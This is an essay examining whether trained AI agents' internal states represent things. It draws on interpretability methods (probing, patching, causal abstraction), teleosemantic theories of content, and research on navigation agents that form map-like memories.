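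Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction instead of replacing them. Researchers often choose the direction by subtracting the average activations after a yellow lamp from the average after a blue one. Adding this difference during a yellow trial should make the agent turn left, and subtracting it during a blue trial should make it turn right. The control is to add a random vector of the same length. Researchers also need to check that the agent still walks normally, since a large enough push will disrupt any network. Patching is less likely to cause this problem because it copies values the network actually produces, but it can still create a combination of values that never occurs in ordinary use.

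Neuroscientists ran experiments like this on animals before anyone ran them on large networks. Pohl and colleagues cite work from 1990 in which researchers stimulated neurons in a monkey's brain that respond to motion in one direction. The monkey's reports of which way things were moving shifted towards that direction. This is stronger evidence than a general disruption of behaviour would have been, because the change fits what the neurons supposedly represent. Observation can also provide evidence. If a neuron's activity predicts the animal's errors when the stimulus stays the same, the neuron may be helping to produce them, though something else might cause both.

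Some critics argue that intervention tests are circular. Even if they aren't, a successful patch in the corridor agent would show only that B controls the turn, as a lever controls which track a train takes. To learn more, researchers have to vary what the agent should do with the same information. In one version of the task, the agent sometimes enters the junction from the opposite side. If steering towards B makes the agent turn left whichever way it came in, B works like a trigger. If steering makes it go to the same door from either side, which takes opposite turns, B affects behaviour as information about a place would.

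This is a reasonable first answer to Ramsey. The effects of a trigger can be listed one by one, but a state that works as a representation has different effects in different situations. The simplest way to predict them is to suppose that the state stands for a certain thing and that the agent acts accordingly. Yetman makes a related point when he objects to Harding's view, which ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help to explain trips between any two points in the city, not just one route. However, a state can meet this standard to a greater or lesser degree, and two entrances cover only a small range of situations. Researchers have applied probes and interventions to agents with more varied behaviour, including programs that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

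### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching tests one state at a time, whereas causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about every step between a network's input and its output. The theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for research on the inside of networks. Such research needs to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with how a network works.

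Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. One obvious algorithm checks whether the items in each pair match, then compares the two results.

They also give a small, hand-built network that solves the task. Two of its units compare the first pair of items. If x₁ and x₂ are the numbers that code for the two items, one unit outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with x₂ − x₁. The two units have equal activations only when the items match, so we can translate the network's state into the algorithm's first result by checking whether the activations are equal.

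To test the translation, a researcher changes the network and the algorithm together. She runs the network on a matching pair, copies the activations of the two units, and patches them into a run where the items in the first pair differ. In the algorithm, she changes the first result from "different" to "same". If the translation is right, both should now give the same final answer. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this works for every intervention of the permitted kind:

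translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the corresponding intervention

In practice researchers report the percentage of swaps on which the outputs agree.

Unlike the hand-built network, trained networks usually spread each piece of information over many units. Geiger and other colleagues examined a trained network that could do the task and found no groups of units that corresponded to the two comparisons. They did find the algorithm after rotating the space of activations, which amounts to looking at weighted sums of units instead of single units.

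For the corridor agent, the algorithm would have a single variable, set by the lamp, that determines the turn. A good match would confirm that B has this role. But the algorithm is the same whether we label the variable "the lamp was blue", "the food is on the left" or "turn left", so a good match isn't evidence for one label over the others. Geiger and colleagues assume that a network's inputs and outputs already have contents, and ask what this implies for the states in between, but what the corridor agent's inputs are about is part of the question.

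Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more general objection. A rotation is a linear map, meaning that each new quantity is a weighted sum of the old ones, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, then on fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm for its task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Geiger and colleagues, summarising the result, add that the network should give the right outputs and be large enough for the algorithm to fit.

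This happens because, if each input produces its own pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the input as a numbered cloakroom ticket identifies a coat. A complicated enough map can then use the pattern to look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. In that case, the map contains the algorithm, and the network only provides a distinct label for each input.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Ann". Using non-linear maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to language models whose weights were still random, and the outputs agreed on up to 100% of swaps. They also matched it to small trained models that cannot do the task.

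The problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear maps, but they need a reason for that restriction, because some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, in which the direction of the activations encodes the symbol and their size encodes its place in the sequence. A linear map would miss this. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, which is the dilemma in their title.

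Geiger and colleagues reply that we usually want to explain more than the behaviour we have already seen. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm under any map, but they think such a claim explains little unless it helps to predict what the network will do with new inputs. A map that only lists known cases can't do this. For the corridor agent, researchers could find the direction that encodes the lamp in corridors of 10 steps and then use it unchanged for patching in corridors of 30. If the patches worked there, and the same procedure failed on an untrained network, they would have good evidence that the structure is in the agent and not in the map.

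This answers the objection for practical purposes, though it makes "implements" a matter of degree. Sutter and colleagues' own finding that they needed simpler and simpler maps to get a perfect match as training progressed supports this answer. So a map's simplicity does seem to reflect something about the network, even if no sharp line separates simple maps from complicated ones.

### What memory adds to the senses

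The raw-input baseline for probes has a counterpart in a single formula. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, define representation as the information that an agent's internal states carry about its environment beyond what its sensors currently show. They want to exclude devices like a digital camera, whose internal state matches the scene in great detail but only because it copies what came through the lens. Their measure is

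R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|M,S)

E is the relevant feature of the environment, M is the agent's internal state and S is what its sensors show. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone looks at it and 0 afterwards. The first term is the uncertainty about E that remains, on average, once the sensor readings are known. The second is what remains once the internal state is known as well. R is therefore the uncertainty that the internal state removes.

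For the corridor agent at the junction, let E be the door with the food. Each door is equally likely and the junction always looks the same, so the first term is 1 bit. If the agent remembers the lamp perfectly, the second term is 0 and R is 1 bit. If its memory is right 90% of the time, and errs equally often for each door, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

and R is about 0.53 bits. Being right nine times in ten is worth only about half a bit because the agent's state never shows which trial is the tenth.

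| Corridor agent at the junction | Uncertainty given sensors | Uncertainty given sensors and memory | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect memory | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Memory right 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| No memory | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Perfect memory, and marks on the floor show the correct door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Marstaller and colleagues tried the measure on a harder version of Beer's catching task. Their agent had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones as they fell diagonally. Its four sensors had a gap in the middle, and most readings could come from either kind of block, so it had to combine readings from different moments. The researchers evolved ordinary neural networks and networks built from logic gates, with 200 separate runs of 10,000 generations for each kind. As a baseline, they measured R in 100,000 random networks of each kind.

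On average, both R and performance rose over the generations in both kinds of network. Among the logic-gate networks at the end of evolution, those with higher R tended to perform better (rank correlation 0.55), and 18 of the 200 runs reached a perfect score. The neural networks showed no significant correlation, and none scored perfectly, though the best got 77 of 80 trials right. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that neural networks of this type form memories less easily. The results support the idea that R tracks something useful to an agent, but only the logic-gate networks provide evidence that better performers had higher R.

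In the last row of the table, marks on the floor show the correct door all the way to the junction, and R is 0 even for an agent that remembers the lamp perfectly and ignores the marks. Without the marks, the same memory gives an R of 1 bit. R also changes at the start of an ordinary trial. It is 0 while the lamp is lit, because the sensors show the lamp's colour, and 1 bit one step later, when the lamp is out. R therefore depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its internal state. It leaves out any representation of something the agent can currently see, and any memory that duplicates what the sensors show. Patching could detect such a memory. If researchers swapped the agent's stored bit while leaving the marks in place, and the agent turned the wrong way, that would show it was relying on its memory.

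R also has the limits of any measure of information. The unit with no outgoing connections would score a full bit. The score is 1 bit whether E is the lamp's colour, the food's location or the turn that earns the reward. Marstaller and colleagues say that representations in their sense can misrepresent, but R does not measure whether they do. Suppose the corridor agent's memory was wrong 90% of the time, so that it was usually in B after a yellow lamp. The agent would nearly always miss its food, but R would still be 0.53 bits, because the memory would carry as much information about the lamp as one that was right 90% of the time. The memory is wrong only if B is supposed to go with a blue lamp, and the formula contains nothing about what any state is supposed to do.

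## What decides what such a state is about?

The corridor agent's state B might be about the lamp, the food or the coming turn, and it can be wrong only by some standard. Teleosemantic theories take this standard from functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and breed by doing so. An organ can keep its function even when it can no longer perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin, which we say malfunctions because secreting melatonin is still its function. If B has a function that depends on where the food is, misrepresentation could be the same kind of failure.

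Natural selection gave hearts their function, but any function in the corridor agent would have to come from its training. Something can persist because of its effects without having the function of producing them, contrary to one simple theory. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, mentions a well-known counterexample: if gas escaping from a hose poisons everyone who comes to mend it, the leak will last, but poisoning people is not its function. Butlin thinks learning from feedback is a better candidate for a source of functions because, like natural selection, it can build up complex adaptations and enable a system to reach the same result reliably. So turning left in state B may have the function of getting food. Theories of content differ over how to get from that function to what B is about.

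### What learning made use of

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state comes to represent something when learning puts it in control of behaviour because of what it indicates. Butlin illustrates this with a bird whose visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the bird pecks in that state and the pellets taste good, learning connects the state to pecking, so the state triggers pecking in future. The connection formed because the state occurred when red pellets were in view, which meant that pecking in that state was rewarded. Dretske called this a structuring cause, and for him it is why the state represents red pellets.

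On Dretske's account, B represents the food as being behind the left-hand door, because B's correlation with the food's location explains why training connected B to a left turn. If B had still followed the blue lamp but the experimenters had placed the food at random, turning left when in B would have led to food no more often than turning right, so the connection would not have formed. If there had been no lamp and B had followed the food's location through a smell, the connection would still have formed. The correlation between B and the left turn can't explain the connection, because the connection produces that correlation.

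Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that Dretske assumed that a state already indicates something before learning puts it to use. In an artificial network, training can shape what a state responds to and what it does at the same time. This doesn't change the conclusion, since we can still ask what would have happened if the food had been placed at random.

Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) raises a harder problem about what it takes to indicate something. Dretske at first required a state to correlate perfectly with what it indicates during learning. On that view a state could be wrong only later, in changed surroundings, but agents also make mistakes while they learn. Dretske then relaxed the requirement, but a state correlates imperfectly with many things at once. Suppose the lamp points to the correct door on 95% of trials and the agent's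 memory of the lamp's colour is right on 90%. When the agent is in B, the lamp was blue 90% of the time, and the food is on the left 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). If the agent always turns left in B, the correlation with the turn is 100%. If we chose the strongest correlation, B would be about the turn or, if we ruled that out, the lamp. It would never be about the food, because B correlates with the food only through the lamp.

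Buckner concludes that the relaxed version can't settle what a state represents. But Dretske can choose the correlation that explains the learning rather than the strongest one, and that is the correlation with the food, even at 86%. It is still hard to decide how specific the content is. If the experimenters had put a pebble behind the door instead and rewarded the agent for reaching it, the same connection would have formed. By the reasoning that favoured the food over the lamp, B might represent only that there is reward on the left.

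### What the rest of the network needs

In Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, what a state is about depends on the system that uses it. She distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, the system that acts on it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains the distinction with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. This is the right response if an eagle is nearby, so the call means that there is an eagle, even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes often trigger it.

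Papineau's general method for working out a state's content starts with the consumer's purpose and what the consumer does in response to the state. The content is the condition that ensures that this behaviour achieves that purpose. The producer and the consumer can be parts of a single animal, so they could also be parts of a single network.

In the corridor agent, the producer is whatever stores the lamp's colour, and the consumer is whatever converts the stored bit into a turn at the junction. The consumer responds to B by turning left, and we can take its purpose to be reaching the food. Turning left reaches the food only if the food is behind the left-hand door, so B represents that the food is there. B's content doesn't include the lamp, so if a fault produced B after a yellow lamp, and someone had moved the food to the left, B would be true by luck.

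On this account a state can even be wrong most of the time. Suppose food behind the left-hand door is worth 100 and food behind the right-hand door is worth 1. An agent that can barely see the lamp should turn left whenever the chance of food on the left is above 1 in 101. It would spend many trials in B with the food on the right. B would still be about food on the left, because turning left gets the agent food only when the food is there. Papineau says the same about nervous monkeys. Most of their eagle calls could be false alarms, because missing an eagle is far worse than looking up for nothing.

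Papineau also has an answer to the worry about reward. A heart helps circulate oxygen and so keeps the animal alive, but its specific function is its most immediate contribution, pumping. If the lungs fail, the heart is still doing its job. Similarly, the steering part of the corridor agent has done its job once the agent reaches the food. If the reward signal fails to arrive, the steering hasn't failed. So B is about where the food is, and reward explains only how B came to be about it.

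*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises another objection, that teleosemantics explains the content of representations a system already has but not how the system first comes to have any. We identify a state's content by looking at how something downstream uses it, but such use already presupposes the kind of organisation whose origin we wanted to explain. This seems less troubling in the case of the corridor agent. Its weights are random at first, and nothing in it reliably uses the lamp's colour. Successful trials strengthen the connections that led to them, and we can describe every step without mentioning content. A consumer acquires its function once its effects have helped to preserve it. There may be no definite trial on which B first represents anything, but that doesn't mean B never represents anything, since many things that exist have no definite beginning.

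### What explains success

Shea appeals to both a system's history and how its parts work. He starts from what he calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that natural selection, learning or an organism's own survival has stabilised. He also counts outcomes that a designer intended, but sets those aside when he asks where original content comes from.

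Shea's toy example is a machine that moves along a line. One internal quantity, r, varies with the machine's position. Another, t, changes at random until the machine reaches a power source and recharges, which fixes t at the value for that place. The machine moves at a speed that depends on t − r, so from then on it returns to the power source wherever it starts. Suppose the power source is at 10 and the machine is at 4. The machine moves right until the difference, initially 6, is zero. If noise makes r 2 too high throughout, the machine stops at 8 instead. He explains success by saying that r and t correctly represented where the machine and the power source were, and failure by saying that r misrepresented the machine's position.

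The difficulty is again that r correlates with more than position. If light falls on the workbench from one side, r also correlates with the brightness where the machine stands. But the correlation with brightness helps explain the machine's success only if we add that brightness varies with position, whereas the correlation with position helps explain it directly. Shea calls information that helps explain success directly "unmediated explanatory information", and holds that a state represents what it carries such information about.

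The same reasoning applies to the corridor. B's correlation with the food's location explains by itself why the agent finds food, while its correlation with the lamp explains this only if we add that blue lamps go with food on the left. So B represents the food's location. Shea also proposes a fallible test, which is to see which correlation would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger. If the lamp is right on 95% of trials and the memory on 90%, the agent finds its food 86% of the time. That would rise to 95% if B matched the lamp perfectly, and to 100% if B matched the food's location perfectly.

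Shea's account allows for "turn left" too. A state can have directive content if its correlation with something it brings about explains the system's success. But not every state in a system can be directive, because something has to adjust the system's behaviour to its circumstances. Shea also expects different stages of a process to have different contents. In the corridor agent, the units that receive the lamp's signal might represent its colour, B might represent where the food is, and the units that drive the turn might represent the turn. Or the network might convert the lamp's colour into a command straight away and store the command, in which case B would mean "turn left". Letting the agent in from the opposite side would show which arrangement it uses.

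The robustness requirement helps with the railway switch, which is much like Shea's example of a rifle's firing pin. The pin passes the trigger's movement on to the cartridge. Each pull of the trigger matches one movement of the pin and one shot, so we learn nothing more by relating the pin to anything farther away. The corridor agent is a little more robust, since it can reach the food along corridors of different lengths. But Shea accepts that where robustness is slight, appealing to representations explains only slightly more than describing the mechanism.

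### Flies or dark specks?

The choice between lamp and food resembles the old dispute about the frog. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies, so the state that triggers the snap might represent a fly, food or just a small dark moving thing. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Jerry Fodor's complaint that functions can't settle such questions. Selection favoured frogs that snapped at small dark things, but since those things were flies, saying that it favoured frogs that snapped at flies fits the history equally well.

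Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's state represents. Karen Neander held that a perceptual state represents the features of the environment that it has the function of responding to. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, this makes the frog's state about small, dark, moving objects. If we extend her view from perception to memory, B is about the lamp. B would then be correct even if someone moved the food after the lamp went out, and the agent would be unlucky. Shea concludes instead that the frog's state is about food. Responding to small, dark things benefits the frog only because they are usually nutritious, so the unmediated explanation includes food.

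We have good reason to side with Shea when a state has more than one kind of cause. Suppose the corridor agent could enter B because of a blue lamp, a smell or a sound from behind the door. On an account like Neander's, B would be about a lamp or a smell or a sound, which leaves out what the three have in common. If the agent responds only to a single lamp, the case for saying that B is about food is weaker, because there are no different causes to unify.

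Even then, some choices remain open. Shea admits that his toy machine's t could represent the location of a power source or of something worth reaching, because the machine never has to tell these apart. B could also be about either food or something worth reaching. Similarly, an agent that learns to fetch a coin which always lies at the right-hand end of its world could be after the coin or the right-hand end. Shea advises against looking for more precision than the system has, which seems sensible, since a one-bit memory can't capture all the distinctions English makes between things that might lie behind a door. It matters much more whether B is about the lamp or the food, because B would be wrong in different situations depending on the answer.

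### When states resemble what they are about

A map represents a city partly by resembling it. If one dot lies between two others, the place it marks lies between the places they mark. According to structural theories, a set of states represents things whose relations to one another mirror the relations among the states. This doesn't settle what the corridor agent's memory represents. The memory has two states whose only relation is that they differ, which matches the two lamp colours, the two doors and the two turns equally well.

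Resemblance is more informative when there are more states to compare. Suppose the corridor leads to a round room with eight doors, and a lamp shows which door has the food by lighting up in one of eight colours. The experimenters paired colours with doors at random, so similar colours often belong to distant doors. If the agent's states are most alike for neighbouring doors, they match the layout of the room and not the order of the colours. They also match the directions in which the agent might turn, unless it enters the room from different sides.

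Resemblance alone is too easy to find, because we can pair any eight objects with eight states and define a relation that holds between two states whenever their objects are neighbours. Shea therefore counts a structural correspondence only if the system exploits it and it directly helps to explain how the system performs its task. The agent would exploit the likeness between its states if, on finding a door locked, it used that likeness to try the doors on either side. On this view, a system can use structural resemblance as it can use correlation, and the system's function still determines which resemblances matter.

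Resemblance also comes up in a dispute about what makes a representation a model. The leading view among philosophers is that models are structural representations, so their format makes them models. The alternative, which fits reinforcement learning better, is that models differ from other representations in their content. Butlin describes a program called R-Max, which uses a look-up table to record the state it expects after each action in each state, and plans by working through the entries. The table is a model because its entries concern what would happen if the agent acted, and it need not be laid out like the environment. B is not a model by this standard, because none of its three possible contents concerns what leads to what.

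### Where learning is heading

Buckner thinks a state's content depends on its likely future instead of its past. He defines this content as whatever in the environment the state is systematically likely to indicate better after error-correcting learning, if learning changes the state at all. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it changes how much weight it gives to different features, and over time its duck state comes to track real ducks more closely. On Buckner's view, the state was already about ducks when the animal could not tell them from decoys.

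This may seem to make the future affect the present, or to define errors in terms of contents and contents in terms of errors. Buckner replies that the animal compares what it predicted with what it now senses. It never compares its state with the end point of learning, so it doesn't need to know where the corrections will lead. Its predictions involve simpler contents that evolution or earlier learning has already supplied.

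Buckner's theory is about agents that detect their own errors by predicting their inputs. He doesn't apply it to networks that an outside teacher corrects, because the teacher would need to know the right content in advance. He also suggests that simple reinforcement learning may produce the more basic kind of content that Dretske described. The corridor agent is therefore outside the theory unless we add a part that predicts what the agent will find behind each door.

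Suppose we do add one, and the lamp and memory are as unreliable as before. The predictions will fail on 14% of trials. Learning could perfect the memory and reduce this to 5%, but no further, because the lamp is the agent's only evidence. B would then match the lamp every time and the food 95% of the time, which seems to make B about the lamp. Now suppose there is also a faint smell of food that the agent has not yet learned to use. Learning to use it would make B follow the food more closely and the lamp less closely, so Buckner's definition would favour the food. It is odd that a smell the agent does not yet use could change what B is about now.

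The theory is more appealing as a guide to experiments. Buckner discusses chimpanzees that take food only when a dominant rival can't see it. Researchers agree about the data but have argued for two decades about whether such a chimpanzee represents what the rival sees or only the line of its gaze. Observing how an animal revises its expectations after a mistake might show more than another test of its present behaviour. With a trained network, researchers can resume training and watch what a state comes to track.

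### Does the function belong to the agent or its designers?

Engineers decided that finding food would earn reward. Perhaps B's function comes from them, as a thermostat's comes from its designers, and so B has only derived content.

Shea holds that learning from feedback gives a behaviour a function, whatever the source of the feedback. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, even though the parent chose when to smile. Similarly, the engineers chose what to reward, but nobody chose which activations would store the bit or what they would track. If the engineers wanted the agent to find food but wired the reward to the wrong door, the agent would learn to go to that door. Its memory would then be about whatever was behind that door, regardless of what the engineers had intended.

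*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that training differs from natural selection because mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces error. This difference matters little if having a function requires only that something persists because of its effects. Reinforcement learning also involves trying actions, often at random, and keeping those that work.

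Butlin does think the kind of training matters to whether a system is an agent. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories through supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct output for each input. It meets Dretske's conditions for agency, since a pattern of activation might come to cause the answer "panda" because it occurs with pictures of pandas. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be an agent. Its answers have no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

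In reinforcement learning, the system's action affects its next input, and what it learns depends on reward over a whole episode. The corridor agent gets no reward for stepping forward, but training strengthens that action because it leads to the junction and then to food. Butlin calls this kind of behaviour instrumental and argues that it gives the whole system a goal and makes the system an agent. A heart has a function but no goal. A system can have a goal in his sense without having anything in mind.

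Butlin also considers a network that learns by supervised training to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour. He denies that it is an agent, because its own learning was not sensitive to the consequences of its actions. The point extends to content. Suppose a teacher trains a second network to reproduce the corridor agent's moves, and this network ends up with the same weights. It learned to turn left because "left" matched the teacher's answer, and would have done so even if there had been no food in the building. By Dretske's test, B is about food in the original agent, but in the copy it is about which move is correct, which is close to "turn left".

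### Frozen agents, copies and Swampman

If history can make this difference, two identical networks can represent different things, and one might represent nothing. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble an exact duplicate of a living person. This Swampman behaves like the person but has no history of evolution or learning. Teleosemantics therefore implies that his states have no content, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

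Shea accepts the result and tries to make it plausible by imagining two monkeys that appear in the same way. One reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. He argues that when they first appear, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. Once reaching grapes has helped keep the first monkey alive and shaped what it has learned, a miss is a real failure. Shea therefore has to deny Swampman content only at the start, whereas theories that rely on evolution alone would deny it even after a lifetime of learning. Landau and Keren think this allows that AI systems might represent things even though they never evolved.

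Engineers often stop an agent's learning after training and copy its weights to other machines. Butlin holds that a frozen system is still an agent, because its behaviour still results from its learning. Unlike Swampman, a copy has its weights because those weights helped the original find food, just as a newborn animal has a heart because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood. So B should keep its content when someone freezes or copies the network, even in a new building where a blue lamp means food on the right. There the copy would be wrong about the food on every trial until further training gave its states a new function.

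A network that had the same weights by chance would be a true Swampman. If its weights were also frozen, it could not learn, so it could not acquire content as Shea's monkeys do, however often it found food. This is the most uncomfortable consequence of a historical theory, because the network's insides and behaviour would exactly match those of a trained agent. A defender can reply that the trained agent finds food because turning left in B led to food before, while the chance network's success has no such explanation. This is a real difference in why the two networks succeed, but it doesn't affect what either will do next.

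### Is content only a gloss?

Frances Egan denies that there is a special relation for all these theories to explain. She makes three claims in *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*: calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a substantive relation between it and what it is about, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and attributing content always serves a practical purpose. New Books Network's *Deflating Mental Representation* describes her view that these attributions are glosses on neural mechanisms, indispensable in everyday psychology but not to be taken literally. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents this as an alternative both to realism and to the view that representation is a fiction. Because Egan thinks the vehicles are real, her view is more than a convenient way to predict behaviour, unlike Daniel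 Dennett's intentional stance.

According to *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), Egan argues that the mathematical function a mechanism computes is enough to explain a cognitive capacity. For the corridor agent, that function maps the lamp signal and the junction signal to a turn. Saying that B represents food on the left would help people see why the computation interests them, but the explanation would be complete without it. So for Egan, any of the three contents could be a good gloss, depending on what we want to explain.

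The computation alone can't explain why the agent succeeds in its original corridor, because the agent performs the same computation in a building where blue lamps go with food on the right, and there it always fails. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* argues against Egan that content plays an explanatory role in some areas of the field. But Egan could add to the computation the fact that blue lamps go with food on the left in the original corridor. Together, these explain the agent's success without assuming that B represents anything.

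Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan can be a realist about vehicles while treating content as pragmatic. There is some reason for doubt. Nothing in the corridor agent's activations marks which ones make up B, so researchers look for those that correlate with the lamp or the food. Some idea of what the state might be about has therefore already guided their choice of vehicle. Egan could answer that this is only how researchers find the vehicle, and that patching then shows independently that the vehicle controls the turn.

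Shea argues that a purely mechanical description misses patterns. A system may reach the same place from many starting points and in response to many different signals. Described input by input, this looks like a long list of unrelated responses, whereas a state that stands for the place explains them together. The corridor agent has only two responses to explain, turning left at a blue lamp and right at a yellow one, so Egan's position is hardest to refute in this case. On Shea's view, a stored location would explain much more in an agent that used it to find its way from hundreds of different places, including some where it had never started in training.

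## Do agents that learn to find their way build maps?

An agent whose usual route is blocked should be able to reach its goal by a way it has never taken if it has stored where the goal is, but not if it has only learned a series of turns. The psychologist Edward Tolman tested this idea on rats in the 1940s, and researchers have since tried versions of his test on trained networks.

### Tolman's shortcut test

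In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path. They then blocked that path and opened several new ones, one of which led almost straight to the food. Many of the rats took it. Psychologists usually read this as evidence that rats have a "cognitive map". Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that psychologists misread Tolman by treating him as an early believer in mental representations.

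In the experiment, a light hung above the food during both training and testing, so the rats could have found the shortcut by walking towards it. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, put people in virtual mazes with the same layout. People did not pick the direct corridor when there was no distinctive cue near the goal. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed a dozen replications with rats, squirrel monkeys and humans, and found shortcutting in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, the subjects preferred paths next to the one they had learned.

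Even a real shortcut doesn't require much of a map. An ant that wanders looking for food can return to its nest by a nearly straight path, though biologists disagree about whether ants have maps. The ant may only be adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. If it has gone 3 metres north and 4 metres east, its nest is 5 metres away to the south-west, whatever lies in between. A map would also include the layout of the area, such as where the walls are.

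So an equivalent test for a network needs obstacles and no beacon at the goal. Researchers also have to show that the network's memory contains information about the layout that its sensors don't currently supply, and that changing this memory changes the agent's route to match. Ideally the agent should use the same memory for several journeys, since a learned route works for only one.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

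Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, ruled out beacons by training agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses without sight, hearing or touch. At each step, an agent received its goal's location and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimetres of it. An ordinary recurrent network with no part designed for mapping controlled the agent.

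Wijmans and colleagues trained the blind agents for about two billion steps, then tested them in 18 houses the agents had never been in. The blind agents reached the goal on 95.1% of trials, compared with 94.0% for an earlier sighted agent with a depth camera, but they took longer paths. The researchers scored efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the path the agent took, counting failures as zero. The blind agents averaged 62.9% and the sighted one 83.0%.

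The agent can use its sensors to find the direction of the goal at every step, by subtracting its own position from the goal's, so it can head straight for the goal without a map. But it has no information about walls. The researchers therefore compared it with a "Bug" algorithm, which heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it gets round. They gave one version of the algorithm the better way round each wall. That version always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46%. The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls, but they were evidently doing more than the Bug algorithm does.

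The agents had learned to detect collisions. If an agent tries to move forward and its position hardly changes, it has probably hit something. A linear probe of the network's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96% accuracy.

The researchers tested how far back the agents' useful memory went by rebuilding it at each step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travelled 89 metres on average. This is good evidence that the agents used information from hundreds of steps earlier, but it doesn't show what the information was about.

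### Transplanting a memory

The next experiment resembled one from the 1970s in which a person carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure and showed it where food was hidden. Once released, the chimpanzee took shorter paths between the hiding places than the person had taken.

Wijmans and colleagues let a blind agent find its way from a starting point to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent with the same design. The second agent had to get from the same starting point to the same goal. It averaged 85.0% efficiency, compared with the first agent's 62.9%.

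That comparison slightly overstates the memory's value, because the second agent had its own training and the researchers left out the trials on which the first agent had failed. They also ran two fairer controls, in which the second agent started with either a blank memory or the memory of an untrained network that they had moved along the first agent's path. The trained network's memory beat both controls by 13 points of efficiency, and the untrained network's memory was no better than a blank one. So the trained network had learned to store something useful about the house.

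The memory was equally useful for the journey back from the goal to the start. A list of turns would have to be reversed first, but a short list of places to pass through would serve in both directions, and there is reason to think the memory was partly like this. In a sample of trials, 62% of the first agents' paths included at least one loop that led nowhere, and these loops averaged about 8 metres. The second agents cut them out. The researchers also trained another network to work out from an agent's memory where the agent had been, and this network did worse on the loops than on the rest of the path. The first agent had largely forgotten the loops, so the second could take a shorter route without comparing alternatives on a map.

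Some of the second agent's shortcuts crossed floor that the first agent had never touched, such as a diagonal across a room whose sides the first had followed. On trials where the first agent had been less efficient than average, points on the second agent's path averaged 32 centimetres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 55 centimetres on the return journey. These distances are modest but hard to explain if the memory held only a record of the first agent's path.

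The transplant is also weaker evidence of use than patching, because the second agent trained with the transplanted memories and so could learn to read them. Its success shows that the information was in a form that a network of this kind could use, but not that the first agent had used the same information in the same way. In Baker and colleagues' terms, this is Level 2 evidence. The experiment with shortened memories gives Level 3 evidence, meaning evidence of use, but only for the first agent's memory as a whole.

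Finally, the researchers trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area marked in both it and the true plan by the area marked in either. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. Some plans correctly included walls that the agent had never been near. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. But the decoder had been trained on many houses, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that it needed this knowledge to fill in unvisited places. It was also a large network, much more powerful than a linear probe, so some of what it drew may not have come from the agent's memory.

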